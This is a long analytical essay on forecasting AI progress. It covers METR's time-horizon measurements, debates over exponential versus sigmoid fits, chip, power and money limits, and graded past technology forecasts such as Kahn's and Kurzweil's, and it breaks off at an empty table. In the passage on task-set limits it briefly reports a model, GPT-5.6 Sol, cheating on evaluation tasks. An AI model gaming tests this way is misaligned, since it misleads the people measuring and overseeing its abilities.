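METR warns against reading too much into these numbers. A researcher who co-wrote the original paper said in a piece for METR that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also reported that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. The people whom METR times start each task without background knowledge, like a new hire, so an employee who knows the project would often finish sooner.

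Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human testers are few and unrepresentative. This is a serious objection to the length of the time horizons METR reports, but a weaker objection to their growth rate. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human completion times in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

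An error that depends on task length would change the doubling time, though. METR's enlarged set had 31 tasks that it thought would take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them. If its guesses for the others are too high, the recent acceleration is partly an error. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so a rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models went through most of this easy range between 2023 and the end of 2024, which may explain some of the speed-up in those years but cannot explain the growth since then.

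The task set also has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. By METR's count, none of the 228 tasks took a person more than 30 hours, and according to Metavert only five took 16 hours or more. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Near that limit, estimates depend heavily on which tasks are included and how cheating is counted. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about seven when METR left out the publicly available tasks. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks, Metavert reports estimates of 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR excludes those attempts and over 270 if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of the three robust.

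If the tasks are too easy to measure further growth, growth could appear to flatten when it hasn't. The tasks in the November update remove that problem for now, but they also show that the headline number depends on answers a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

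OpenAI's internal data suggest shorter horizons on real work, but still rapid growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on those that take four to eight. Putting the middle of each range into METR's formula gives a 50 percent horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, or one doubling in about five months. This calculation is rough. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds that at 80 percent success OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies.

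### The case that the turning point has passed

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve, or sigmoid, to METR's original horizons for 15 models by release date. Each model was the best of its time, and they ranged from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

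A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR originally estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, the models released closest to the fitted inflection point. The fit therefore implies a ceiling of around 200 minutes.

Ge and colleagues compared several curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between fitted and measured horizons. The error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots of these figures give a typical miss of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for the exponential.

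This comparison favours the sigmoid because the sigmoid was fitted to minutes, while METR had fitted the exponential to logarithms of minutes. Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 10 minutes when the measured value is 5.4, and gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 190 minutes when the measured value is 173. The first estimate is nearly double the measured value, and the second is 10 percent too high. The squared errors in minutes are 21 and 289, so the second error counts about fourteen times as much as the first. When the errors are measured in logarithms and squared, the first counts more than forty times as much as the second.

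A curve fitted to time horizons in minutes depends almost entirely on the last few models and barely uses the first five years of data. For example, a sigmoid with a ceiling of 200 minutes and an inflection point in June 2025 passes close to the 2025 values but gives GPT-4 a horizon of roughly ten seconds. METR measured about five minutes, yet this thirtyfold error adds almost nothing to the total squared error. A 20-minute error is large for a model with a 5-minute horizon but small for one with a 3-hour horizon. Logarithms suit these data better because METR's uncertainty is also proportional to the horizon, often a factor of two in each direction.

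Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect flattening. They divided a model's ability into a base component, which comes mostly from training on large amounts of text, and a reasoning component, which comes from training a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first such reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Their formula for reasoning models is

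h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

where *b* and *r* are the base and reasoning components, each a sigmoid in the release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Other models have only the base component. The estimated inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. In this account, reasoning arrived just as the base was levelling off and kept total growth going. Without another breakthrough of similar size, growth would soon stop.

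They supported this with a theorem about a product of sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point and levels off after the last. In between, its percentage growth rate keeps falling as one component after another levels off, so the theorem cannot explain why METR's doubling time got shorter after 2023. The fitted formula can explain it because it has reasoning arriving suddenly in 2024, a case the theorem does not cover.

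The reported errors are not much help in judging the two-part model. Its error was 204 with sigmoid components and 2,875 with exponential ones, which Ge and colleagues took as a sign that sigmoids were more plausible. But when γ₂ is close to zero, the exponential version becomes a single exponential like METR's, which had an error of only 340. A formula that includes another as a special case cannot fit worse if both minimise the same error. The exponential version had the larger error because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks and then scored them on horizons. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

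They also present their conclusion modestly, as a competing hypothesis. They call continued exponential growth plausible and write that their goal "is not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own". In the abstract, they argue more boldly that the data do not support exponential growth even over short periods. It is easy to defend the claim that flattening was possible, but whether the inflection point had already passed could be tested quickly.

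### The models that came next

Metavert lists the following horizons on the enlarged set of tasks:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 |
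| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 |

All six estimates are above the implied ceiling of a little over three hours. The enlarged set gives somewhat longer horizons than the one Ge and colleagues used, and GPT-5's estimate rose by 55 percent. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage puts it at about five hours, which is still well below the whole interval for Claude Mythos Preview. The 15 models in the preprint also do not include Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes in December 2025, almost seven weeks before the preprint's date.

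The two-part model is harder to test because its projections were close to those of METR's exponential until July 2026. The reasoning component can only double after its inflection point, and by then the base component has little growth left, so the model's ceiling, roughly calculated, is below 20 hours. If GPT-6 Astra completes week-long tasks half the time, it has passed that ceiling too, although the evidence is second-hand and comes from a new set of tasks.

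METR's original exponential trend, a doubling every seven months, also proved too slow, though it was off by much less than the sigmoid. Extending it from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours gives about 8 hours by April 2026, less than half the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview.

The idea of separate components has held up better than the forecast. OpenAI has published a chart of how well its models predict text after their initial training, before they learn to reason. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the chart as showing that prediction barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and reasoning. That is close to what Ge and colleagues proposed. But prediction began improving again with GPT-5.3, so the base component had paused rather than reached a ceiling. The measurement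 also used limited text, and some readers suspect that the flat stretch is an artefact.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* isolates the base component in another way, by making models answer without writing out intermediate steps. Under that condition, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of only about three minutes, but the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. On this evidence, ability without written reasoning grows much more slowly than ability with it, but it has not levelled off.

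### Flattening forecast too early

In his essay, Alexander responds to the slogan that every exponential becomes an S-curve. He accepts that exponentials end, but argues that they need not end just when someone analyses them. His main example is Ge and colleagues' forecast, and he gives two other cases in which experts repeatedly predicted a levelling off that did not come.

One example is the United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates. Successive projections showed the decline slowing almost at once, but the rates kept falling at a steady pace. The decline must slow eventually, as projected, because a birth rate cannot fall below zero. Alexander says the decline may recently have slowed in South Korea, while birth rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling.

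The other concerns solar power. The International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that new solar capacity would stay near its latest annual level or drop, but installations kept growing. Extending the exponential would have given better forecasts year after year. The forecasters who expect solar production to stagnate in 2026 may be repeating the agency's mistake. At some point, though, such a forecast will be correct, and the factories now idle are a specific reason to take this one seriously.

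These cases show that experts can be biased towards expecting flattening, but not that forecasts of flattening usually fail, because Alexander chose conspicuous failures. A sceptic could cite Chicago's population, American car production and the efficiency of coal plants, all of which flattened when people expected growth. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts are a fairer sample because they applied one rule to every technology. Their extrapolations showed no significant bias in either direction up to 11 years ahead.

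Alexander suggests defaulting to Lindy's law for trends whose causes nobody understands. The law uses a trend's age to estimate how much longer it will last.

### Several curves that fit equally well

METR rejects a logistic trend for its time horizons because it has seen no slowdown, and because when only the left side of an S-curve is fitted, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason not to trust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it is not evidence that the ceiling is far away.

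*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an early 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, shows that the data rule out little. It uses a model from educational testing that estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each task, so that two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The analysis considers four paths that ability could follow over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, two paths allow acceleration, and the fourth levels off at a ceiling.

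All four paths fitted the existing results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. For tasks that take a person a month, the expected date for a 50 percent success rate was September 2028 on the straight line and November 2027 on the more strongly accelerating path. For tasks that take a person 125 years, the dates were July 2032 and December 2029. On the path with a ceiling, models almost never reached either level.

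A METR researcher replied that the analysis omitted models from before 2023, and that a straight line or a slight acceleration would probably fit the whole record best. The writer added the older models and still found little difference in fit. Although the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' sigmoid was wrong, this result supports the cautious version of their argument, that METR's data alone could not rule out a ceiling in early 2026.

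### Chips, power, money and data

Knowing what causes a trend can reveal a limit that the curve does not show, such as the thermodynamic limit on the efficiency of coal plants. The equivalent limits for AI are the supply of chips, electricity, money and training data.

Money is the simplest limit to calculate. By Coyle and Hampton's figures, a dollar buys about 20 percent more GPU computation each year, so a developer who wants four times as much computation every year has to multiply spending by about 3.3 annually. Starting from $10 billion a year, the developer would be spending $1.2 trillion a year after four years. After eight, the annual bill would exceed the whole world's output, so growth at that rate must stop well before then.

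But under this limit, growth would remain exponential at a slower rate, at least for a while, instead of leveling off like an S-curve. With a constant budget, falling chip prices alone would still double the available computation about every 3.7 years. Better algorithms would add to that by getting more from the same chips.

In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 developers could train a model with about 10,000 times as much computation as was used for GPT-4. It expected electricity to be the tightest limit, followed by chip production and data. Such estimates depend on how fast companies build power plants and factories, which can change with their incentives. They still narrow the possibilities far more than a ceiling estimated by fitting a curve to past growth, because readers can check each part of the calculation separately.

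Another forecast of this type concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes the faster recent trend to rapid growth in this kind of training and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent of a developer's computation, it can grow tenfold a year for two years before it uses the entire budget. After that it can grow only as fast as the budget. The doubling time in November was 3.6 months, which shows no sign of this slowdown yet, but the forecast covers another year.

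Reinforcement learning also needs tasks with results that someone can check quickly. This may explain why models have improved so much at coding and mathematics but do worse on open-ended research. If so, progress in judgement could level off while progress in software continues, and a single curve for "AI capability" would hide the difference.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most recent inside assessment of these limits, based on 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. Outsiders cannot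 check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up. So even a forecaster who knew exactly when chips or power would run short would not know how much progress could come from using existing chips better.

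Every exponential ends, so the horizon cannot double forever, but this does not show that growth will stop before AI can do work that transforms the economy. Suppose the best models can now complete 40-hour tasks. If they are three doubling times from the inflection point, the ceiling is nine times the current level, at 360 hours, or about two months of work. If they are five doubling times away, the ceiling is 33 times the current level, or about eight months of work. The consequences of these two ceilings would differ greatly, but so far both curves would have been within 11 percent of an exponential.

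Even a complete stop would take time to notice. If the horizon has been doubling about every four months and stopped growing today, it would be half the extrapolated value after four months, and a single measurement can easily be wrong by that much. After eight months it would be a quarter of the extrapolated value, which is harder to attribute to chance. Comparing several models on the same tasks would reveal the change somewhat sooner, because their measurements share many of the same errors.

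## How past forecasts from technology trends turned out

Hindcasts show how well a rule would have predicted prices. People who expect a transformation also predict which machines will exist, what people will do with them and how society will change as a result. The dates set for several well-known predictions of this kind have now passed, and graders have checked each one.

### A list for the year 2000

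In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. About thirty years later the economist John Kay, in *The future is not what it used to be*, compared a version of the list with what had happened. The Hudson Institute had correctly expected fast data processing, fax machines, real-time banking systems and perhaps even pocket phones. Its main mistake in electronics was to expect people to use terminals connected to a giant central computer instead of their own computers.

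Kay found that very few forecasts outside electronics had come true. People did not commute by personal flying platform, light cities with artificial moons or live in undersea colonies, as had been predicted. He suspected that the extraordinary progress in electronics had misled people about how fast everything else was changing.

Kay chose his own examples, but a more systematic check found the same pattern. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each of the 100 forecasts from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 were. He also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were accurate, and no other field did better than 50 percent.

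The futurist Andy Hines later graded the same list, trying to be strict, and found that 49 percent of the forecasts had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close. His result suggests that the overall score does not depend much on who was on the panel, though the check was not fully independent because he had worked with Albright and already knew his result.

Computing forecasts may have scored better partly because they were easier to make. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the four best-rated forecasts, and large companies already used computers in 1967. Human hibernation for months or years, one of the four worst-rated, would have needed a medical breakthrough that nobody had begun to make. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each forecast was, so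 there is no baseline to compare the scores with.

Albright attributes his result to a sustained trend in computing. Falling costs made innovation cheaper, which let more people experiment and kept the trend going. If he is right, his result supports forecasting from trends, at least in fields with a sustained trend.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list of 100 forecasts. Since this could mean several things, Muehlhauser compared it with their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. They must therefore have given each forecast on the main list a probability above 83 percent. Their accuracy was close to 83 percent in computing and communication, but about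 half that across all 100 forecasts.

Some of the failed forecasts were only late. Kay's examples of failure include effective appetite control and vehicles that run on storage batteries, which were rare when he wrote but are now ordinary products. The list would score better today, but forecasts made thirty-three years ahead that came true twenty years late were of little use to anyone planning for 2000.

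### The end of work

TIME's February 1966 essay *The Futurists* collected professional forecasters' expectations for the year 2000. Computers would replace manual workers, secretaries and most middle managers. By one estimate, only 10 percent of Americans would work, down from about 40 percent in 1966, and the rest would in effect be paid to be idle. Even families without a worker would have $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 dollars.

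Nearly half of all Americans had a job in 2000. Adjusted for inflation, the forecast income that TIME reported for families without work was three to four times the median American family's actual income that year.

In *Postscript Re*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) uses this forecast as an example of how trends mislead clever people. He overstates the forecast, claiming TIME predicted that nobody at all would work. He says that TIME considered it a reasonable extrapolation from legitimate data, and that technology and productivity did keep growing exponentially. He suggests that it failed for reasons such as the public's rejection of nuclear power, growing inequality and an entrenched work ethic.

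Even apart from those causes, the forecast was wrong because it required productivity to grow much faster than it had been growing. If the share of people who work falls from 40 to 10 percent, each worker has to produce four times as much to keep output per person the same, which over 34 years takes productivity growth of 4.2 percent a year. But the promised income was also at least four times that of the median family in 1966, so output per worker would have had to rise about sixteenfold, or 8.5 percent a year. American productivity had grown by about 3 percent a year since the war. At that rate, with only a tenth of people working, output per person would have been about a third lower in 2000 than in 1966.

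The forecasters based their predictions on how fast computers were improving, not on the productivity trend. They assumed that the whole economy would soon follow.

Forecasters also misjudged how people would want to live. A TIME essay described the housewife of 2000 programming her kitchen computer and inspecting grapefruit by video phone. By then, about 60 percent of American women were in the labour force, a change that had little to do with computers. Sceptics quoted in the essay expected remote shopping to flop because women like to get out of the house and handle the goods, but they were also wrong in the long run. The essay concedes that social and political changes are much harder to forecast than technical ones.

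### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil's record can be checked more closely because he made so many dated predictions and based them on his law of accelerating returns. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and further ahead. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies predictions about AI, split the part on 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers from the online forum LessWrong to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* gives the results from nine of these volunteers and from a second group recruited through another website. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 judgements. Kurzweil graded the 2009 predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010).

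| Predictions for | Graders | Right | Undecided or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Second volunteer group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The columns for the volunteers' ratings combine "true" with "weakly true" and "false" with "weakly false". Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists 52 percent of the predictions as "false" and only 12 percent as "true", not counting the "weakly" ratings.

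Kurzweil defends his score partly on timing. He says that he specified his predictions by decade, so one that comes true a year or two late is "essentially correct". For example, he had expected the best supercomputers of 2009 to reach 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion operations per second, and IBM was already building one for 2012. He adds that his critics had said he would be off by decades or centuries, not by a few years. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks his whole picture of the future is absurd.

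But timing explains little of the gap between his grades and everyone else's. He rated only 12 of his 147 items (he split the text differently from Armstrong) "essentially correct". Without them, his score would still be 78 percent, almost twice the volunteers' figure. Most of the difference comes from how he interprets his own predictions. He had predicted that by 2009 people would commonly have personal computers embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, citing evidence that included music players clipped to shirts and a travel jacket with many pockets for gadgets. He also counted the printer on the desk, and suggested that a processor with several cores is several computers, to show that people typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies.

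The volunteers also had discretion in grading the predictions. Readers of the results pointed out that graders may not know which products already exist, and that whether a vague prediction seems true depends on how charitably it is read. The two volunteer groups' results for the same book differed by 12 percentage points. The graders disagreed almost as much as the scale allows on one prediction about 2019, that a student's lack of a computer would rarely be a problem because computing would be everywhere.

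The score also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted these as two predictions, and one of the graders marked the first false and the second true. This gave Kurzweil one correct prediction out of two, even though the intelligent roads he expected had not come into use.

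The graders also did not account for how difficult each prediction was. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told them to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. The best-rated prediction for 2019 was that an underclass would still exist. The hit rate among useful predictions may therefore be even lower than the overall 24 percent. But most bold and detailed statements about life twenty years ahead are false, and Armstrong suspects that other people's predictions from 1999 would have scored much worse.

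The accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions fell from 42 percent at ten years to 24 percent at twenty. Some of this drop is probably due to the longer horizon, since few trends keep the same pace for two decades. But he also predicted stranger things for 2019 than for 2009, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop is due to the horizon alone.

*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on Kurzweil's record, claims that many of his failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020, and concludes that he usually gets the direction right and the pace wrong. This is plausible, but the essay attributes it to Armstrong's analysis, which mentions it only as other people's suggestion. Armstrong proposed grading the 2019 predictions again in 2029, in case Kurzweil is a decade early, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as he thinks. The score will very likely have risen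 by then. Most of the predictions stay true once they come true, so the score would rise under almost any theory of progress, as long as some progress continues.

### Where Kurzweil went wrong

A prediction such as "most people will dictate their text by 2009" comes true only if chips become fast enough, someone builds a dictation program that works, and people prefer it to typing. The trend in computing is direct evidence only for the first condition.

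Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power itself were too high, and the error grew with time. The fastest supercomputer of late 2010 was about an eighth as fast as he had expected for 2009. An eightfold error is not unusual after about ten years. For transistor prices, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a range that extends about tenfold in either direction over that period. In 2005 Kurzweil forecast that by 2023 a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁶ operations per second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that, by his own later data, the real figure was about a hundredth of that.

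Even so, he was right that computers would become vastly cheaper, smaller and more portable. The predictions that failed most completely needed new kinds of devices as well as faster chips. The 34 graders all agreed on only five of the 105 statements for 2019, and they marked all five false. These five include phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye, projections that people would mistake for someone physically present, and a "fully convincing" artificial environment for touch. Simulating touch over the whole body, for example, is a problem of motors, materials and comfort as much as computation.

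In other cases the technology arrived, but people used it less than Kurzweil expected. He reported in 2010 that a dictation program had become the most popular free app for the iPhone, yet people went on typing most of what they wrote. He had also expected most meetings and teaching to take place remotely by 2019, but most people still met in person, even though the technology had been good enough for years. A few months later, schools and offices moved online because of the pandemic, using much the same software. Armstrong had told his graders to ignore this, since it didn't affect whether the prediction had been right for 2019.

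One anonymous reader sorted 31 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 by whether they were purely about technology or also depended on how people would take it up. Kurzweil got 6 of the 7 purely technological predictions right, but only 5 of the other 24. In 12 cases, the technology was available but he had misjudged the demand. The count includes many half points, and no panel has repeated it. Another reader instead compared fields, and thought Kurzweil was too optimistic about new hardware and biology but much better on software. For example, he expected chips made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but manufacturers were still using silicon. He also correctly expected neural networks to be in wide use by then, which few people in 1999 would have believed.

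### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasters have also underestimated technological progress. According to TIME's essay, leading American scientists scoffed at the idea of an accurate intercontinental missile soon after the Second World War, and Britain's Astronomer Royal called the prospect of space travel "utter bilge" in 1956. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik the following year. Forecasts that trends would flatten sooner than they did, like those for solar power, also underestimated progress.

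For AI, the best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it asked experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments) how well AI systems would do on several tests by mid-2025. The experts gave an 8.6 percent probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 percent. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions of this kind, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 percent, and the superforecasters about 10 percent.

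Four misses in the same direction amount to little more than one surprise, because all four forecasts would fail together if AI as a whole improved faster than people expected. But in 2026 the institute concluded from recent test results that the median expert on its newer panel was again substantially underestimating progress.

Other forecasters, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress over the same period. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-writers, describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and far surpass people by the end of 2027. In early 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but the quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development the scenario places two years after its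 start would take about three years.

Like Kurzweil, Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded themselves, but they published numbers that anyone can check and reported a result that counts against their own scenario. Some of them had also expected slower progress than the scenario shows. In their timelines update for the first quarter of 2026, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months, compared with seven months in METR's original trend. The measured trend had therefore sped up, even though progress in 2025 had fallen short of the scenario.

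These grades cover only the first nine months of *AI 2027*, the easiest part to get right. Its most dramatic claims, about automated research and its consequences, are set in 2027 and can't be graded yet. The institute's results have a similar limit, since they test forecasts of the trend rather than of its effects. An expert who greatly underestimated AI's progress on mathematics problems might still correctly predict, or even overestimate, how many mathematicians will lose their jobs.

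People recorded these predictions in advance and later graded all of them, which makes them better evidence than the older examples. The 1960s forecasts that people still repeat are mostly the ones that turned out to be ridiculous or uncannily accurate. TIME's essay is remembered for its forecast of the end of work, but hardly anyone quotes its report that even the gloomiest forecasters expected a world population of no more than about 6 billion in 2000, which was almost exactly right. The older examples can therefore show what kinds of mistakes people make, but not how often they make them.

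### Errors in the trend and errors in the consequences

In information technology, forecasters have done better on the trend than on its consequences. Albright's panel judged most of the 1967 forecasts about computers correct, but the predicted economy in which only a tenth of people worked never came about. Kurzweil's forecast of 20 petaflops for supercomputers was off by a factor of eight, but they reached that speed a few years later. A similar delay does not explain the failure of the travel jacket forecast. The difference between trend and consequences may be larger than it appears from the scores, because many of the successful forecasts about computers were forecasts of falling cost or rising capacity in different words.

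Projecting the trend is still risky. Kurzweil's hundredfold error built up in only 18 years, and both the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and Kokotajlo's group misjudged the pace of AI within three. Those errors went in both directions, whereas forecasts of how technology would change daily life usually predicted too much change too soon. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, by Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, concludes that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. There is a model for predicting the price of a transistor, but no comparable one for predicting how many people will want to hold their meetings by video.

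Outside computing, rapid trends often did not continue. Forecasters in the 1960s had seen aircraft go from biplanes to jets within a working lifetime, and they expected ballistic rockets that could carry passengers anywhere on Earth in 40 minutes. The 82 scientists surveyed by the RAND Corporation agreed that there would be a permanent base on the Moon long before 2000 and that people would have landed on Mars. Medicine had just brought most infectious diseases under control in rich countries, and according to Kay's *Why the future is not quite what it used to be*, futurologists expected it to conquer cancer next. These forecasters made the mistake of extending a rapid trend in their own field, and advocates who extend today's trend in computing are reasoning the same way. Computing was the exception among the fields on Kahn and Wiener's list, but nobody could have been sure of that in 1967.

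Forecasters also lose no points for omissions in any of these scores, because graders can mark only the predictions on the list. Kahn and Wiener missed the personal computer, and TIME's futurists missed the movement of women into paid work, which changed more lives than a kitchen robot would have. A low hit rate therefore means that forecasters picked the wrong changes, but it doesn't measure how much changed in total.

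## What our place in history says about the odds

One can also judge the odds of a transformation from how often history has changed pace, without looking at any forecaster or technology. That frequency gives a starting probability, or prior, which evidence about computing can then raise or lower. The prior strongly affects the conclusion. If evidence is ten times as likely to appear when a transformation is coming as when it is not, a person who started at 30 percent should move to 81 percent, but one who started at 0.033 percent should move only to 0.33 percent.

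Both of these priors come from the dispute between deBoer and Alexander, which began in 2024. The lower one follows from deBoer's argument in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*. Cosmologists assume that the Earth has no privileged position in space, and he wants commentators to assume the same about their position in time. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years. He allows them another 50,000, which he considers conservative, and compares the total of 300,000 with a long human life of 100 years. He calls this .33 percent of human existence, but the correct figure is 0.033 percent, so his error understates his own case by a factor of ten. He concludes that it is a bad bet to assume that such a short period is special, especially as people naturally tend to overrate their own times. He doesn't rule out a special time, but he says the claim needs extraordinary evidence.

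The calculation treats every century as equally likely to contain the great event. Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, argue that this assumption has no foundation in cosmology. On large scales the universe looks much the same everywhere, so astronomers can average over space and say whether a galaxy is typical. They cannot average over time in the same way, because the universe changes. For example, a galaxy's ordinary matter is all gas at first and almost none of it is gas at the end, and no epoch in between is the normal one. They add that giving up the principle that our time is typical means only that "typical" has no clear meaning until someone specifies what the comparison is with, not that our time is special.

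### Years, people or progress

Alexander makes the same objection with numbers in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He loosely follows an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, and distinguishes events by what they are spread evenly over. Asteroid strikes are spread over years, so the chance that the biggest one in human history falls within a given 100-year life is about 0.03 percent. Great playwrights are spread over people. About 7 percent of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now, so the chance that the greatest playwright so far is among them is roughly 7 percent. He thinks inventions are spread over technical and economic progress, much of which has happened recently.

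As a check, he points out that humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, during a false missile alarm in the Soviet Union, which was within deBoer's lifetime. He says the biggest climate shock also falls within that lifetime. He jokes that these "three-in-a-thousand coincidences" keep adding up, which repeats the arithmetic error he has just corrected. In footnotes he concedes that the Cuban missile crisis may have been worse, and that a larger climate shift happened 130,000 years ago, though over several thousand years. The exact ranking hardly matters, since no century before the twentieth could have had a nuclear near miss.

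Alexander first measures progress by world output, which rose from about $40 trillion a year to about $120 trillion during deBoer's life. By that measure, two thirds of all growth happened in those roughly 43 years. But adding 100 bushels to a harvest of 10,000 is a much smaller achievement than raising a harvest from 10 bushels to 100, even though the extra grain is about the same. He therefore prefers logarithms, which count each doubling equally, and estimates that about 20 percent of logarithmic growth happened during deBoer's life. To allow for the slowdown since the mid-twentieth century, he repeats the exercise with total factor productivity, reads about 15 percent off a published chart, and settles on that figure.

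The 20 percent figure depends on the starting date. If a threefold rise is a fifth of all growth on a logarithmic scale, the world economy has grown about 3^5, or 243-fold, since that date. Output at the start was therefore about $0.5 trillion ($120 trillion divided by 243). By the usual estimates, output passed that level within the last two thousand years, long after farming had spread.

Just before farming began, there were perhaps four million people. If each lived on the equivalent of $1,000 a year, world output was $4 billion. The economy has since grown 30,000-fold. The natural logarithm of that growth is 10.3, and deBoer's lifetime accounts for about 11 percent of it. Measured by income per person, his lifetime accounts for about 19 percent, because much of the earlier increase in output came from population growth.

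| What the events are spread evenly over | Recent period | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
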